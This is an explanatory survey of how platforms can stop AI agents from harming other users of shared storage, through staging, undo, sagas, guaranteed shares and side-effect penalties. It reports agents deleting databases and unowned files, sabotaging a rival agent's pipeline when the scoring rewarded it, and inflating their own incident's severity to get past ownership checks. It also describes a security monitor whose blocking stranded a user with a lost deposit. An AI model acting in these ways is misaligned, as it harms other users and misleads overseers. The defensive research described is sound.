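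| Delayed deletion | The deleted data, hidden or frozen | Anyone with the right to restore it | A fixed period, often days or weeks |
| Versioned storage | Earlier versions of the data | Anyone allowed to write an old version back | Until someone removes the old versions |
| Saga | A counteraction for each finished step | The software that runs the task | As long as the counteraction still works |

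### Staging and transactions

Staging means preparing a change separately and applying it to the shared copy later. Railway's dashboard, for instance, collects a user's changes to a project, shows what they would alter, and applies them only when the user deploys them. A's agent could stage its clean-up the same way. A reviewer would see `/groups/B/raw` among the proposed deletions and discard that entry before anything is deleted.

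However, a staged deletion frees no space, so the agent can't load the dataset until someone applies the deletion. Some systems can't stage changes at all. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a live cluster of machines, where an agent has to apply a change before it can see whether the change works.

A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent is compacting the results table and crashes after deleting the old rows but before inserting the compact ones, the database restores the old rows. This protection ends when the transaction commits, which can be sooner than the agent expects. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed every update before returning, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. A transaction also doesn't prevent the damage from a bad decision that runs to completion, such as deleting all of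 B's rows.

### Delayed deletion, old versions and sagas

When an agent deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026, Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Abdelwahab announced that the API now has the same delay and that Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Railway (2026) repeated the announcement in its 1 May changelog, citing the incident as the reason.

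Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a volume for deletion, according to its reply in the support thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. During the 48-hour delay, the volume is frozen, so its data is safe but nobody can browse it, according to another thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, Railway told a customer that even its own staff can't shorten the delay.

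That last rule is useful for agents. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a longer window of 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately. An agent with permission to delete and to empty the trash could destroy data in two steps. An agent might also mistake a delay for a failure. meirelon saw the volume still listed and kept repeating the deletion, and an agent in the same position might look for another way to delete it.

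If the data platform keeps A's 11 terabytes of intermediate results for 48 hours after the agent deletes them, the volume still has only 4 terabytes free during that time, and the agent may look for more to delete. The platform could let A waive this delay for files that A owns and can recompute, but never for files that belong to B or C.

Versioned storage helps when an agent overwrites a file, whereas delayed deletion doesn't, because nothing has been deleted. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent runtime that saves a file's old contents to Git before each write and groups the saves from one turn so that it can undo that turn's writes together. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots of local and remote state together, since a task may create a file and update a database, and undoing only one would leave the two inconsistent.

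Some actions affect systems that keep no old version for the agent to restore. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed *sagas* in 1987 for long tasks made up of separate steps. Each step *Tᵢ* has a compensating action *Cᵢ*. If the task fails after step *k*, the software runs the compensations in reverse:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tₖ*, *Cₖ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

A saga compensates for completed actions without restoring the earlier state exactly. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel, a car and a flight and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the car and the hotel, but the hotel may charge a fee and may already have turned another guest away.

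Undoing an action often requires information that the action destroys, so the undo has to be planned in advance. In Lyu and colleagues' system, every tool has three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need, such as a copy of a database that is about to be deleted. The second performs the action, and the third reverses it. The system deletes the saved material once the agent's session commits.

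Agents are unreliable at improvising recovery. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a change succeeds but the confirmation is lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying made the change a second time in 53.3% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice. Two newer commercial models showed a similar gap.

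An *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, eliminated duplicates on the three tasks whose services checked it. Most services in the test did not check the key, so duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of all trials. Recovery actions can also create duplicates, because if A's agent restores missing rows and gets no reply, it may add them again.

### Agent runtimes with undo

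Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building undo into the software that runs agents. They argued that people can judge an action more easily by its result than by reading the code before it runs, so the agent should act first and its user should then accept or undo the result. Before deleting an email, for example, the runtime could keep its own copy. For actions that it can't undo, *GoEX* limits the possible damage, perhaps by letting the agent read email but not send it. Keeping every version takes a lot of computing resources, so they suggest saving the state only at chosen checkpoints.

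This works well if the user who reviews the result is also the one who would suffer from a mistake. On the data platform, a reviewer in A might see 10 free terabytes and accept the result without knowing that B's measurements are gone.

Atomix separates running a tool from making its effects final. It treats three kinds of effect differently:

- It runs reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the task fails.
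- It holds back changes that it can store temporarily, then applies or discards them.
- It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the whole transaction commits.

Each transaction has a position in a fixed order, *e*(*T*). For each resource *r*, a marker called the *frontier* records how far earlier work has finished. A transaction commits only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* that it read or may change.

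If an earlier task could still change the results table, an email announcing the compacted table has to wait.

Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks and made 30% of tool calls fail. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. With six other methods, it finished between 0% and 7%. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%, but handled irreversible actions much worse. The next table shows how many messages the agent sent in 500 trials where the task failed and no message should have been sent.

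| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with sending labelled as the wrong kind of effect | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 messages it should have sent. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero but needed more code for each tool. An operator should worry most about the last row, because somebody has to label every tool correctly. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If the first email goes out and the second keeps failing, the system can only report the failure.

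A newer runtime, *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), goes further by staging the whole task. The agent works on a private view of its files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon checks all the changes and messages together before releasing any of them. In tests on 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent caused the forbidden effect every time. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45.

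One of these workflows resembles A's clean-up. In it, a command stayed inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work but would have deleted more files than the policy permitted. Cordon detected this and discarded the deletions. In a separate test of failed tasks, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks.

Cordon's designers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that its rules cover, so the perfect score is little evidence of how Cordon would handle unfamiliar risks. The prototype copies the agent's working files before it runs a command. This works for a code repository, but a 100-terabyte volume with 4 terabytes free has no room for a copy and would need storage that records only the differences.

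The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents. Even fewer had one that could reverse effects outside the agent's own system.

### When others have built on the change

Undo is harder on a shared resource because other people keep changing it. Suppose the results table has 1,000 rows, and A's agent replaces it with an older copy that lacks C's latest 100. B's nightly job then adds 50 rows before A notices the mistake.

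| Event | Rows in the table | C's latest 100 rows | B's 50 new rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | 1,000 | Present | Not yet written |
| A's agent overwrites the table | 900 | Missing | Not yet written |
| B's job adds its rows | 950 | Missing | Present |
| A restores the saved version | 1,000 | Present | Missing |
| A undoes only the agent's change instead | 1,050 | Present | Present |

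Restoring the saved version recovers what C lost but erases the work B has done since that version was saved. The result looks perfect to A because the table is exactly as it was before the agent changed it.

*Selective undo* reverses one past change and keeps later ones. If *before* and *after* are the sets of rows on either side of the agent's action, and *now* is the current set, the table should become

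(*now* \ (*after* \ *before*)) ∪ (*before* \ *after*).

Reversing the agent's changes to a table removes the rows it added and restores the ones it deleted. To identify those rows, the platform must have either saved the table both before and after the action or logged each change.

The formula isn't enough if B has since edited one of the same rows. *Baseline* (2025), which deals with versions of structured data, gives a sensible rule for the simplest case: if someone has already overwritten the mistaken value, undoing the mistake should have no effect. A person needs to decide what to do in other cases.

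Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. Each result was the same for all four files they tried.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Later edit lost | Undo postponed | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
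| On the same line | Later edit lost | Undo postponed | Undo postponed |

In Git, a common way to undo the latest commit is to move the branch back by one commit. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports a larger test of undoing the first of two changes while keeping the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 attempts. Selective methods did better but were less reliable when both changes affected the same structure.

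These experiments made the changes one after another. On a live platform, B's job could add a row between the comparison and the restoration, so the storage service has to do both in one indivisible step. The agent's tools can't be relied on to prevent such conflicts. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that Claude Code's own file-writing tool rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it, but the file-writing tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI do not. With all three products, an agent that writes through the command shell overwrites any edit another person has made in the meantime.

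Later work can also depend on the mistake without touching the same rows. If C calculated an average from the 900-row table and published it, putting the rows back would leave the average wrong. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in failed tasks by checking whether a restore point is consistent with later work that has already been committed. If no such point exists, the system blocks the restoration.

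Restoring an old version also changes shared data, so it needs authorisation like any other change. Group A has no right to replace the results table, even with an old version that A considers correct. The storage service should carry out the undo, after asking any group whose later work it would alter.

### Whether recovery will work in time

A recovery copy is of little use if the agent can delete it too. The ordinary backups of the PocketOS database belonged to the volume that the agent deleted. On the data platform, the maintenance role should not be able to remove old versions, empty the trash or shorten the delay. At least one copy of B's measurements should be on another system, under a credential that no agent holds.

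Backups can also fail without an agent's involvement. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*, weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4 has kept the details private, so the agent's involvement is unconfirmed.

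No one disputes that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* reports a loss of several hundred days of work and a new premiere date in 2027. A practice restoration might have exposed the fault in time to fix it, regardless of who deleted the files.

Someone also has to notice the loss before the recovery period ends. Suppose B opens its old measurements once every 240 days, and the agent deletes them at a random point in between. The chance that B looks within 48 hours is 2/240, or less than 1%. Even a 30-day window gives B only a 1 in 8 chance. The storage service should notify B directly as soon as it queues the deletion. A restoration link sent only to the person who requested the deletion would reach A, and A's agent may not mention B's files in its report.

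### What cannot be undone

Restoring a backup can't undo a message that people have read or retrieve data that they have copied. A refund may reverse a payment, but only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* therefore treats compensation as weaker than prevention for messages, disclosures and irreversible payments. A platform can hold such actions until the end of a task, as Atomix does, or require joint approval.

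The platform first has to know which actions are destructive. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use, on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 irreversible, judging each tool by its broadest effect. These are draft ratings. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 75 stayed the same and most of the others moved closer to irreversible.

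Whether an action can be undone often depends on circumstances that can't be inferred from the tool's name. For example, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. An administrator should treat a tool's actions as irreversible until someone has tested recovery on the platform where the tool will be used.

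### When a safe refusal leaves someone with the loss

Stopping an agent can also cause a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a user whose agent is trying to rent an apartment. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application falls through. It then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly blocks the demand and ends the task, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

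Bhatia and Neuman argue that security engineers count such a refusal as a success because they judge the decision and ignore what happens to the user. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the issuer of a capability token for an action with real-world effects should also put a compensating action in the token. Existing agent systems keep compensating actions in the task plan, which another company's agent may never see. That agent does receive the token, so it would get the remedy along with the authority to act. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a credential that allows someone to incur a cost should also allow the remedy, in answer to the possible objection that recovery belongs in planning rather than authorisation.

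A token can release a held payment but can't recover a forfeited deposit. For losses like that, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to consult the user before it stops. It would tell the user what it has finished, what it can reverse and what they will lose, then let them choose. They have no solution for when the user is asleep and can't respond.

They also suspect that easy recovery could make developers careless, so that they let the agent guess more often instead of asking. They suggest that the agent's record should permanently include every rollback, even one that repaired everything. Nobody has measured whether this carelessness occurs in agent systems, but recording rollbacks takes little effort and is useful anyway.

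The proposal would help Group A if the platform refused to load the dataset after A's agent had deleted only 6 terabytes of intermediate results. A would have lost results and gained nothing. The best remedy here is to go on to delete the other 5 terabytes, but A wouldn't learn of this option from a bare refusal.

Deciding in advance how to undo an action is riskier when the resource is shared. If A's token for compacting the results table included the instruction "restore the previous version", using it after B's nightly job would erase B's new rows. The token should instead let A request an undo, and the storage service should determine what it can reverse without harming anyone else. If the undo would delete B's data, A has to ask B first.

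## Harm through actions the agent is allowed to take

Most of the mechanisms described so far protect B and C by controlling what A's agent does to things they own or are using. The agent can also harm B and C by using only what belongs to A. For example, it can fill the volume with A's dataset and leave no room for their nightly jobs.

Kanchi's study of competing agents shows how well a platform can prevent the first kind of harm, and how the second can continue afterwards.

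### Two agents in competition

Each run of the study has two agents, both using the same model. Each agent's written assignment names its own resources, but its role also lets it act on the other agent's.

In the main experiment, the agents prepare separate software releases on a shared build system. Each must finish a pipeline of jobs by round 12, and both pipelines wait for the same limited pool of machines. In simulations, an agent that plays perfectly can finish by round 9 or 10 without touching the other pipeline. But an agent can also cancel the other agent's jobs, which lowers the other agent's score from 100 to 0. Kanchi calls such an action a crossing.

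The experiment varied three things. The scoring was either independent or competitive. The prompt either listed the action against the other pipeline as an option or left it out. And it either stated what the action would achieve or did not. That makes eight combinations, and each of three models ran 52 times in each. With competitive scoring, an agent received

50 + (*Sᵢ* − *Sⱼ*)/2,

where *Sᵢ* is its own result and *Sⱼ* the other agent's. Ruining a successful rival was therefore worth 50 points, even to an agent whose own release had failed.

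The table shows how many of the 52 runs included a crossing. Each "not listed" row covers two combinations, with zero crossings in both.

| Scoring | Action against the other pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its payoff | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
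| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its payoff | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout, so a change in wording alone took Sonnet 4.5 from never crossing to crossing every time. Stating the payoff had a statistically significant effect on all three models, while competition without a stated payoff clearly affected only Sonnet 4.5. The agents usually crossed knowingly, since in 347 of the 396 crossings that Kanchi recorded on the build system, the agent's reasoning mentioned the scoring formula or its standing relative to the other agent.

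Leaving an action off the list is not a dependable safeguard. In an earlier test with a different shared resource, GLM-5 crossed in one of ten runs when the action was not listed, although Kanchi writes that no model did. GLM-5 also returned empty text in about a third of its calls in two of the unlisted combinations, so some of its zero counts may reflect only failures to answer. Whoever writes the list can also steer the agent. Kanchi notes that an insider could add a rival's resources to the menu, perhaps presented as a performance improvement, and the damage would then be logged as the agent's.

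It is less clear whether the agents gave up a workable honest strategy. The agent that started behind did not complete its own release in any run of the main experiment, so the only evidence that an honest strategy could work comes from simulation.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never crossed in 100 runs, 50 for each model, even when crossing would have been advantageous. However, 20 of those runs didn't list the action at all. In the condition where Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in 9 of 10 runs, the newer models also had only 10 runs each, so their true crossing rates there could be as high as about 26%. They mostly declined because crossing would be harmful or unfair, and mentioned ownership or scope in only about 28% of refusals. A model that reasons this way might be less careful with B's old measurements if it believed that nobody would miss them.

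### Blocking the crossings

Kanchi tested defences in a second setting, a queue of security incidents. Each agent must resolve one incident by a deadline, which requires time in a single escalation slot. The slot goes to the incident with the highest severity rating, even if another incident already occupies it. If both agents rate their incidents honestly, both can finish with two rounds to spare.

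Without a defence, Sonnet 4.5 crossed in 27 of 40 runs, for example by lowering the severity of the other agent's incident. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 crossed in 24 runs and caused 14 missed deadlines, while GLM-5 crossed in 3 and caused none.

One defence was a fixed rule that rejects any action on a resource outside the agent's assignment. The other was a smaller model that is given the proposed action and the assignments, then allows or denies the action. Both blocked every crossing, and missed deadlines fell to zero with the fixed rule and to one with the smaller model. The deadlines are better evidence that the fixed rule works, because it rejects exactly what the study counts as a crossing. With the rule in place, both agents finished in all 40 runs for every model tested, so protecting one agent didn't shift the loss to the other.

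The fixed rule also needs no model calls. The judge made 10 to 30 calls per run, each taking a median of 0.82 seconds. It blocked nothing legitimate by the study's main definition.

However, an agent could still delay its rival by overstating the severity of its *own* incident. GLM-5 did this twice and DeepSeek V3.2 once under the fixed rule, and Sonnet 4.5 did it twice under the judge. One of Sonnet 4.5's exaggerations caused the only remaining missed deadline. Neither defence could catch this, because the agent was editing a record that it was supposed to edit. In a small demonstration, the judge also blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, because the action named that agent's incident.

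A's agent could mark A's routine job as urgent in the platform's scheduler. Because A owns the job, an ownership check would allow the change, even though it could delay B's job. Kanchi recommends checking what agents report about their own work as well as what they do to other people's work. The platform could compare the claimed urgency with a deadline recorded by someone outside A.

### Noninterference

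The strictest protection would rule out every such effect. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this as *noninterference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the test as a comparison. Take any sequence of actions *w* by everyone on the platform. Delete every action by A's agent to get a second sequence, purge(*w*), then run both from the same starting point. The agent doesn't interfere with B if

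view(*w*) = view(purge(*w*)) for every *w*,

where view is what B sees at the end. Unlike an access rule, this definition doesn't mention any mechanism, so no unusual route to the same effect can get around it.

Rushby gives three conditions on single actions that are together enough to prove noninterference, so nobody has to try every sequence of actions. First, if two states look the same to B, B must get the same answers in both. Second, two such states must still look the same to B after the same action is taken in both. Third, an action by A's agent must never change how the current state looks to B.

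The shared volume breaks this last condition. Suppose 4 terabytes are free, A's agent fills them, and B's job then requests 1 terabyte and fails. If the agent's actions are purged from the sequence, the 4 terabytes are still free and the same request succeeds. This can happen whenever A can take space that B could otherwise have used. Goguen and Meseguer's definition avoids the issue by not assuming that a system's storage is finite, which they call a "convenient fiction".

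The platform could restore noninterference over space by dividing the volume into three fixed parts, but then no group could use space that another leaves idle. The results table can't satisfy noninterference, because the groups set it up to see each other's rows.

Rushby mainly studies a more flexible version, in which one party may affect another only through a named intermediary. In his example, messages may reach a network only through an encryption device or, for their addresses, a separate channel. The storage service could be the intermediary between the three groups. But Rushby treats the intermediary's required behavior as a separate problem, so the groups still have to decide how much the service should let A affect B.

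### A guaranteed minimum

They could agree that B will always get a certain amount of space, whatever A does, and accept that anything beyond that depends on the others. Let *K* be the volume's capacity, *gᵢ* the share guaranteed to group *i*, and *uᵢ* the space the group would be using after a request. The storage service grants the request only if

Σ max(*uᵢ*, *gᵢ*) ≤ *K*.

The sum counts each group's actual use or its guaranteed share, whichever is larger. A request that keeps B within its share doesn't change the sum, so the service can always grant it. The shares must add up to no more than *K*.

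Suppose each group's share is its current use plus 1 terabyte for its nightly job, which gives A 35 terabytes, B 39 and C 25. A's agent deletes some of A's intermediate results and asks to load the 10-terabyte dataset:

| Deleted | A's use with the dataset | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 TB | 38 | 38 + 39 + 25 = 102 | Refused |
| 8 TB | 36 | 36 + 39 + 25 = 100 | Allowed, but A's own job has no room |
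| 11 TB | 33 | 35 + 39 + 25 = 99 | Allowed, and all three jobs can run |

In the second row, A's agent has made a mistake, but only A suffers for it. A general quota of 3 terabytes for nightly jobs wouldn't protect the other groups, because one group's job could use all 3.

This guarantee is much weaker than noninterference, because B can still learn something about what A is doing by checking whether it can get a fortieth terabyte. It also covers only the resources the groups thought to count. A's agent could stay within its share of storage but copy files so fast that B's job runs out of time, unless B is also guaranteed a share of the disk's bandwidth.

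Guaranteed shares waste less of some resources than of others. If B isn't using its share of processor time, the platform can lend it to A and take it back almost at once. It can't take back disk space that quickly, because it would first have to move A's data elsewhere. With thirty groups instead of three, each share of the volume might be too small for any group's largest job, or much of the volume might stay empty.

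The incident queue could likewise guarantee each of the two incidents enough rounds in the slot before its deadline, since both can finish on time. An agent that exaggerated would then gain only the spare rounds. But a genuine emergency would sometimes have to wait too.

### Penalties for side effects

Nobody can set a minimum for everything that an agent might damage. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want to do something else afterwards. The agent earns an extra reward for each possible future task, and this reward is larger the faster the agent could still complete that task.

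A simple reward of this kind has a bad consequence. If a person is about to eat some food, tasks involving the food will soon be impossible, so the agent gains by taking it away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the real situation with a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. When actions have predictable results, the reward for one future task is proportional to

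min(*γⁿ*, *γᵐ*),

where *n* is the number of steps the task would now take, *m* is the number it would take under the baseline, and *γ* is a number just below 1. An impossible task counts as zero.

Take *γ* = 0.9 and a future task of reanalysing B's measurements, which takes two steps while the files exist:

| What happens | *n* | *m* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the files alone | 2 | 2 | 0.81 |
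| The agent deletes them | Impossible | 2 | 0 |
| The agent reorganises them, which saves a step | 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| B deletes them itself | Impossible | Impossible | 0 |
| The agent stops B from deleting them | 2 | Impossible | 0 |

The agent loses by deleting the files and gains nothing by interfering with B. Without the baseline, stopping B would have earned 0.81.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to reach a goal. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path. In another, the agent has to push a box aside and may get it stuck in a corner. In a third, set in a sushi restaurant, the agent can take a dish from the conveyor belt before the customer eats it. In the four worlds small enough for exact calculation, the agent avoided all side effects and interference. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, where a neural network had to estimate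 the rewards, the agent caused about one side effect per run, compared with three when it had no extra reward.

A simpler penalty for irreversible actions failed in the box worlds because the task required an irreversible step. The agent lost the whole reward whatever it did, so it had no reason to avoid further damage. Group A's request also requires an irreversible step, because the agent must permanently delete something to make room.

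The baseline's starting point also matters. If the baseline starts after A's agent has filled the volume, jobs fail even when the agent does nothing further, so the failures would look normal. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare with doing nothing from the beginning of the task. They leave open how to define "doing nothing" when it isn't obvious.

These future tasks are ones that the agent itself could do, which is a poor measure of harm to others. If A's agent takes away C's right to write to the volume, the agent can still write there, so it loses none of its own options. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward the agent for what others can still achieve. In one of their tests, two agents must each make a box in a locked factory, and there is only one key. An agent that cares only about itself leaves with the key, scoring −24, while the other can't finish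 and scores −123. Returning the key costs the first agent one point and raises the other's score to −33. If *α* is the weight on the other agent's score, returning the key is better when

−25 − 33*α* > −24 − 123*α*,

which means any *α* above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent waits and lets the other use the key first. The two then swap scores, and the total stays the same. A little consideration does nearly all the good here because the favour is so cheap.

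*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the idea for more autonomous AI systems. It gives the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen that should clean up and leave some milk for the next person. It reports no new experiments.

Work on limiting the side effects of language-model agents is at an early stage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts a related side-effect penalty to these agents, using other systems to assess how far a proposed action departs from a cautious default. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a side-effect measure that works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but it doesn't cover agents that use tools for hours, which it leaves to future research.

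### Checking effects before an action

A platform can also simulate an action and check the result, without relying on the agent's training. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains three files that look harmless, but one is a personnel document that the engineer is not allowed to see. The request was reasonable and the assistant followed it, but neither the user nor the assistant knew about the restriction.

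The Sentinel system keeps a record of people, documents and the relations between them. For each proposed action, it works out what would change, applies the changes to a temporary copy of the record, and tests the copy against fixed rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. The copy stores only the differences, so a check takes under a millisecond.

Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 risky requests and 60 safe ones. When prompted to get things done without unnecessary questions, each model broke the hidden policy in 54 to 59 of the risky cases. Adding general rules to the prompt reduced the violation rate in these cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. Sentinel classified 93.0% of all runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter based only on visible content. It caught 267 of 304 violations and wrongly blocked five safe runs.

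Sentinel had a complete record of the invented company, which few real organisations could supply. Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no mistakes if the record is complete and the rules cover every case, but those conditions come close to assuming the result. Most of Sentinel's misses came from cases that the rules didn't cover.

Disk space is easier for the data platform to handle because the storage service tracks how much each group uses. The service can calculate the state a load would leave the volume in and apply the minimum-share formula. This would stop A's agent from filling the volume, even with files that all belong to A.

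A simulation of one action can still miss harm that appears only when someone compares several actions. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and Jain (2026) gave nine models pairs of agent runs that together broke a wider policy. The models approved almost all the actions when they saw them one at a time, but noticed the violation when they saw both runs side by side. Noninterference is also a rule about pairs of runs, because it compares what B sees with and without A's actions. Pandey and Jain conclude that for policies like these, a monitor must either compare runs or accept false alarms.

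### The cost of judging effects

Free space is unusually easy to predict, and it is much harder to work out whether compacting the results table will disrupt a program that C wrote last year. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes from 207 incidents and exploits that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to files. Labels on tools help only a little. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol lets a supplier label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory under the protocol's specification.

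Unwanted changes are also more common when records are linked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent had also changed something without authority, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Across all runs, the rate of unauthorized changes was about 21% to 22% when the target belonged to a series or had related records in another tool, and 9% to 11% otherwise. On the data platform, almost everything in the results table is linked to someone else's analysis. The researchers could count unauthorized changes because they had listed every permitted change for each task, which hardly anyone does for everyday work.

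Judging effects on B also requires knowing what B needs. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has estimates of how much others value each outcome, and acknowledge that they offer no realistic way to get them. Asking the groups would encourage them to exaggerate, as sensitivity ratings do. The groups may also use different scales, so C might call "very important" what B would call "slightly inconvenient". These problems affect minimum shares less because the groups negotiate them once, before anyone knows who will want more space on a particular night.

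Rewarding the agent for the total benefit to everyone else creates a further problem, because a large gain for C can make up for the loss of B's measurements. Alamdari and colleagues also consider counting only the person who ends up worst off, or only losses. In one example, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. Maximising the total puts the doll near most of the others, protecting the worst-off puts it closer to the one farthest away, and counting only losses leaves it where it was. None of these is obviously the right rule for a shared platform, so the groups would have to choose.

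Every useful action has some side effect. Even a well-planned load takes space that B might have wanted next month, so a large enough penalty on side effects would stop the agent from doing anything. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use the strongest penalty that still lets the agent complete its task. But if the only way to make room were to delete B's measurements, that method would weaken the penalty until the agent deleted them. Such a penalty can help the agent choose the least harmful way to do its task, but the ownership rule still has to prevent the deletion.

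Ownership and assignment also matter when an action does no visible damage. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorisation at similar rates whether or not the forbidden action had directly harmful consequences. If A's agent signed in with B's credentials only to look up a file size, a check for harmful effects would not detect the violation.
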